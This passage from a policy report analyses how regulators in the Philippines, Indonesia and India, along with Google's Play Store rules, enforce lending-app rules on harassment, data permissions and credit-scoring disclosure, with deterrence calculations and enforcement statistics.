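Regulators can also enforce rules that take a lot of work to check. The RBI did this when it judged some lenders' interest rates excessive, even though there was no fixed cap to compare them with.

### When a penalty deters a lender

A lender that cares only about profit will comply if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

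Detection here means that the regulator notices a breach, proves it and punishes the lender, since a breach it cannot prove costs the lender little. If a Philippine lender makes 20,000 loans a year and collects an average of 100 pesos more per loan by threatening borrowers' families, it gains 2 million pesos a year.

If a borrower's complaint has a 20% chance of reaching the regulator, and the regulator then has a 50% chance of investigating and, if it does, a 50% chance of proving the case, the lender has only a 5% chance of being punished. The table shows the penalty at which the lender would break even, and any larger penalty would deter it.

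| Chance of punishment in a year | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 million pesos |
| 50% | 4 million pesos |
| 5% | 40 million pesos |
| 1% | 200 million pesos |

The SEC fined Myloan 50,000 pesos for unfair collection. The lender in this example could pay that fine 40 times a year before its threats stopped being profitable. Losing its licence would be a much greater deterrent. If the business were worth 60 million pesos, a 5% chance of losing it would cost the lender 3 million on average, which is more than it gains from the threats. At a 1% chance, the expected cost would be only 600,000 pesos, and the threats would be profitable again.

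An unlicensed operator has no licence to lose, and if officials cannot find its owners, they cannot collect a fine, however large. The operator's only penalty is then the cost of starting again. If a new name, app and website cost 200,000 pesos, the regulator would have to shut the operator down more than ten times a year to make the same threats unprofitable.

The same condition applies to explanations. A lender might save 500,000 pesos a year by sending every refused applicant the same sentence instead of building a system that finds the reasons for each refusal. A modest penalty could outweigh this small gain. But if nobody inspects refusals, the chance of punishment is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter the lender.

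Real lenders do not calculate this precisely, and some have other reasons to comply. A company selling shares to the public, for example, could lose investors over an order even if the fine is small.

### Staff, budgets and technology

Of the four main regulators (the NPC, SEC, OJK and RBI), only the NPC has readily available staff figures. The Philippine Department of Budget and Management lists 135 permanent NPC posts in the 2026 budget, of which 112 are filled. The posts include 60 that the government classifies as technical, five for senior lawyers and two for senior information technology officers. "Technical" is a budget category and does not mean that the holders can analyse software or scoring models.

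These employees enforce privacy law across the whole economy, so the figures do not show how many work on lending apps. The proposed 2026 budget allocated 389 million pesos (about 6.6 million dollars) to the NPC, according to CoinGeek's *DICT seeks over 300m budget for Philippines 2026 digital agenda*. The government's cybercrime coordination centre was to get more than twice as much.

The NPC is small, but it could still carry out simple checks. If one employee needed a day to download an app, start an application and record its notices and permissions, testing the 55 approved apps that Akanji and colleagues analysed would take 55 working days, about a quarter of a working year. Checking whether each lender's notice matched its model would take far longer and need different skills.

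The SEC has a specialised unit, but there is no comparable figure for its staff. The Department of Budget and Management's tables for the finance department and its bureaus do not list the SEC. In 2022 the SEC announced a division to work only on financing and lending companies, according to ABS-CBN News' *SEC creates office to monitor lending firms*. GMA News' *SEC to establish division to monitor financing, lending firms* reports that the SEC already had an online team to search for abusive lenders and review complaints and social media.

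By March 2022 the SEC had cancelled 2,081 companies' registrations, revoked 36 financing firms' licences and ordered 73 lending apps to stop, according to Inquirer's *SEC cracks down on illegal online lenders* (2022). It had also secured the conviction of 76 people in eight cases. These actions show that the SEC has the capacity to enforce rules in general, but validating a credit-scoring model requires different evidence and skills from cancelling a registration.

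The division's duties include developing or buying supervisory technology (software that helps a regulator monitor firms), according to the Philippine SEC's *Functions and Responsibilities*. This does not show which tools the division has or whether they can test an app. The SEC also proposed the limit of five platforms per company, partly to make monitoring easier, according to InsiderPH's *SEC opens path for new lending apps but raises compliance requirements* (2026).

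OJK and the RBI do not appear to publish how many people supervise lending apps or how much they spend on supervision, so the number of lenders per supervisor cannot be calculated for any of the three countries. OJK's licensed market is at least small enough to inspect closely. With 94 lenders and eight registered scorers, a hypothetical team of ten would have about ten firms each. OJK also collects transaction data from platforms, and the RBI has its directory of apps, but neither tool covers refused applicants.

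### Google's rules for loan apps

Google can remove an app from its Play Store without going to court, and its rules apply in many countries. It removed thousands of loan apps and then, starting on 31 May 2023, banned loan apps from accessing contacts and photos, according to PhoneArena's *Google restricts loan shark apps from preying on you or your contacts*.

Google's *Financial Services* policy now prohibits eight permissions for loan apps. They may not access contacts, images or videos, read or write shared storage, read phone numbers, get the phone's precise location or see every app installed on it. The last ban removes a source of scoring data as well as a risk to privacy. The model in the earlier worked example used the other loan apps on the food-stall owner's phone, and an app that follows Google's policy would struggle to list them.

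The policy also requires lenders to:

- disclose their maximum annual cost, repayment periods and an example of the total cost;
- offer no personal loans that fall due in full within 60 days;
- prove that they have the required national licence or work with a licensed lender.

The 60-day rule is stricter than any of the three countries' rules on loan length described earlier. It would exclude both the food-stall owner's four-week loan and the abusive one-week loans that make borrowers move from app to app. But the rule is harder to check than an app's permissions, because an app can advertise a 90-day loan and offer a shorter one after registration. Google also excludes revolving credit from its definition of a personal loan, which gives lenders a reason to present a short loan as a credit line. Google's ban on loans with annual costs of 36% or more applies only in the United States.

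Akanji and colleagues collected apps in July 2025, more than two years after the ban on accessing contacts took effect. Of the approved apps, 26 of 52 in Indonesia and 28 of 55 in the Philippines requested at least one permission that Google prohibits. When the researchers added permissions that Google's list omits but at least one country bans, such as reading call logs, the Philippine count rose to 46 and the Indonesian count only to 27. Google has a separate policy on sensitive permissions, so a permission's absence from the loan-app list does not mean that lenders may use the data freely.

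Some of the apps collected data as well as requesting access to it. The researchers found 166 apps across five countries whose code could send sensitive data over the internet. Of the 148 that ran on their test phone, 37 sent data at launch, and six of those sent several kinds, such as contacts, text messages and lists of installed apps. The test stopped before registration, so it would have missed anything the apps collected later.

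The researchers reported 251 approved apps to Google, including some that broke only the wider list. Google removed 93 and was still investigating others. The researchers also told the national regulators, but mention a response only from Nigeria's. The removals show that Google could act once it had evidence. But outsiders had to find breaches of Google's own rules that simple software could have detected when the lenders submitted their apps.

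Google and national regulators may also rely too heavily on each other. Since 30 October 2025, new loan apps in India have had to appear on a government list of "approved" apps, and Google's written policy has included this requirement since 28 January 2026. The list is almost certainly the directory that the RBI publishes without verifying the entries. Google may therefore treat an app as approved when only the lender's own compliance officer has certified it.

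### Payment firms, industry associations and the police

An operator can rename an app in a day but still needs an account to receive repayments. The World Bank presentation *Digital Credit* (Chien, 2020) suggests that authorities use existing powers over payments, telecommunications and competition to reach lenders that financial regulators do not cover.

In the earlier example, each closure cost the operator 200,000 pesos. If banks also froze an average of 1 million pesos in repayments, the cost would rise to 1.2 million, and two closures a year would be enough to make the threats unprofitable. But payment firms could freeze a legitimate lender's account by mistake, which would stop its borrowers from repaying on time.

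Indonesia has the most visible programme of this kind. Its anti-scam centre blocked 702,833 accounts with suspected links to financial fraud between 22 November 2024 and 30 September 2026, according to *OJK Tangani 330 Aktivitas Keuangan Ilegal, 702 Ribu Rekening Diblokir* (Novalius, 2026). That total covers fraud in general, so it does not show how many accounts belonged to illegal lenders.

Bansal wanted regulators to give industry associations a policing role because they know the business and can put pressure on their members. Indonesia's association, AFPI, had a code that limited data collection, required members to get certification for their debt-collection practices and capped interest at 0.8% a day. AFPI also questioned lending apps' investors before registration. An ethics commission from outside the association reviewed complaints.

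An industry that caps its own prices risks a fine under competition law. Bansal described the price cap in 2021 as part of AFPI's self-regulation, and five years later the competition commission fined the industry over a common interest ceiling. Associations can set standards for data and debt collection with less legal risk, but they have no authority over operators that never join.

The police can identify and arrest people who run unlicensed apps, which a financial regulator often cannot do. Cross-border cases are harder because a raid on a local call centre may leave the app's owners free to hire another. Many Philippine scams involve unregistered lending apps, including some developed overseas, according to the Daily Tribune's *SEC’s Quevedo driven by long gov’t service* (2025).

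The number of police complaints about lending-app harassment is uncertain. According to the Inquirer, the Philippine anti-organised crime commission said in July 2025 that most of the 156,000 complaints the police recorded each month came from people harassed after using lending apps. That would mean more than 78,000 a month, about 190 times the monthly number of harassment complaints to the SEC that year. A gap this large suggests that the figures measure different things, though victims may also prefer to go to the police. The commission itself was handling about 15,000 cases.

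### Whether abuse fell or moved to unlicensed apps

Indonesia's closure figures give little sign that illegal lending is disappearing. The task force stopped 11,873 illegal lenders from 2017 to the end of 2025, or roughly 110 a month, and about 119 a month in the first eight months of 2026. OJK acknowledged in September that illegal lending keeps reappearing (Saputra, 2026, *Pinjol Ilegal Masih Bermunculan, OJK Ungkap 951 Entitas Dihentikan*). Online lenders made up most of the 1,220 illegal financial businesses that the task force had acted against by the end of July (CNN Indonesia, 2026, *OJK Tutup 1.220 Entitas Keuangan Ilegal, Mayoritas Pinjol*).

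A steady rate of closures could mean that operators reopen under new names, that new operators replace the old ones, or that the task force can process only about that many cases a month. To tell these apart, officials could check how often a newly closed app shares its code, bank accounts or phone numbers with an earlier one.

Apps can also remain available after they are removed from an official register or app store. Akanji and colleagues used archives and third-party download sites to get copies of apps that regulators had delisted. A borrower could use some of the same sites, where Google's rules do not apply.

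In the Philippines, downloads of lending apps rose by 56.4% in 2024 to 73.5 million, the Inquirer reports. The SEC kept registration of new platforms frozen all year, so the growth must have come from existing platforms or unauthorised ones, which the download figure does not separate.

Some of the unregistered platforms that Quevedo blamed for the harassment may belong to licensed companies. In September 2025 the SEC ordered Microdot, a licensed lender, and nine associated platforms to stop lending, partly because Microdot had not disclosed all its platforms, according to tfa.ph's *SEC orders Microdot Lending to halt activities over missing platform disclosures* (2025). A complaint about one of the undisclosed apps might have been counted as a complaint against an unregistered lender. The apparent shift to unlicensed lenders could therefore include licensed companies moving their worst conduct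 to undisclosed apps.

Other operators pretend to be licensed. In November 2026 the SEC ordered the people behind several accounts impersonating the lending company Tekwang to stop offering loans, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SEC flags Facebook accounts impersonating online lender Tekwang* (2026). Stricter licensing can encourage impersonation by making a licensed company's name more valuable to fraudsters.

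There is also little research on which measures work. *Responsible Digital Credit* (Izaguirre, Arenaza and colleagues, 2025) found 160 initiatives to protect digital borrowers around the world but did not evaluate how effective each was. Of these, 108 aimed to prevent harm and only 11 to resolve it afterwards.

Even if abuse fell, it would be hard to tell which measure was responsible, because governments and Google changed their rules in the same years. For example, the Philippine regulator amended its rules on contacts in December 2022, and Google's ban followed five months later. Comparing countries provides some evidence but no proof. Few Indonesian apps requested contacts, although Akanji and colleagues found no outright national ban in the Indonesian rules they examined. Prohibited requests were much more common in the Philippines, where they did find a ban. AFPI's code and OJK's licensing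 process may have influenced Indonesian lenders more than a written ban influenced Philippine ones.

Indonesia's 2025 circular, which limits the use of phone data, offers a better test. It took effect at the end of July 2025, the same month the researchers collected their sample. In that sample, 14 of the 52 Indonesian apps requested permission to write to storage. Someone could repeat the check now and compare the change in Indonesia with the change in countries where only Google's rules applied throughout. If requests fell much more in Indonesia, the circular was probably part of the reason.

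### Whether newness or weak legal force explains the lack of enforcement

A regulator might not enforce rules on scoring models because it cannot check whether lenders comply. Chien's presentation lists regulators' lack of technical expertise and the secrecy of lenders' systems as risks of algorithmic scoring. Rules can also go unenforced because they are not binding or are too new for any case to have finished.

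The rules' age and legal force help distinguish between these possible causes. If newness were the main cause, regulators should already have enforced the older binding rules on explainability.

| Rule | Since | Legal force | Known sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report lending apps to the SEC (Philippines) | 2019 | Binding | Yes |
| Do not harvest contacts for debt collection (Philippines) | 2020 | Binding | Yes |
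| Disclose automated scoring and data categories (Philippines) | 2020 | Binding | None |
| Supply an explanation with each outside score (Indonesia) | December 2024 | Binding, with listed penalties | None |
| Give refused applicants reasons (Indonesia) | July 2025 | Binding, but penalties come from other rules | None |
| Validate and explain models (India) | December 2026 | Guidance | None |

India's model rules had been out for only two days by 5 December 2026, which is enough to explain the lack of sanctions. The RBI committee's earlier recommendations were advisory. Two Indian lawyers warned in Legal 500 that smaller finance companies might delay or weaken adoption of the recommendations until the RBI wrote them into binding directions.

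Indonesia's rules are binding but fairly new. Scorers that had already registered had until December 2025 to apply for a licence, and the duty to give reasons for refusals is 16 months old. Philippine officials took less than a year to act against Pesopop under the contact ban, so an Indonesian case could have appeared by now, but one case does not show how long enforcement normally takes.

The Philippine disclosure duties are the exception. They are six years old and come from the same circular as the contact ban, so they share its age, legal force and regulator. They are only a year younger than the duty to report apps, and companies that breach that duty can face fines, suspension or loss of their licence, according to RegAlert's *SEC Memorandum Circular No. 19 s.2019* (2019). Neither newness nor weak legal force can explain why only the disclosure duties have no known sanctions.

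A more likely explanation than a lack of technical skill is that the NPC set its priorities according to complaints. Harassment produces many complaints, and a missing notice about automated scoring probably does not. Technical skill does not fully explain the difference in enforcement, because an official can see that an app has no such notice without knowing anything about machine learning.

India's ban on reading contact lists is a useful test of the argument about observability, because the ban is easy to check but has no visible enforcement record. It dates from 2022 and is binding, yet none of the prominent RBI orders described earlier relied on it. Lenders may have complied, perhaps because of Google, or the RBI may not have checked.

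Whether regulators could enforce a rule against unfair models is still untested, because none of the three countries has had a binding rule with a direct penalty in force for several years. Weak legal force may also be a result of weak capacity, since a regulator that doubts its ability to inspect models may choose to issue guidance instead of a binding rule. The RBI's decision to postpone the 2021 proposal for auditable algorithms is consistent with this, but the RBI may also have been waiting for the technology or the industry to develop.

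Indonesia's regulation on outside scorers could soon provide better evidence. It sets penalties for late monthly reports and for scores without an explanation. If OJK fines scorers for late reports over the next few years but never checks their explanations, the rules' age and legal force could not account for the difference, since both duties come from the same regulation.
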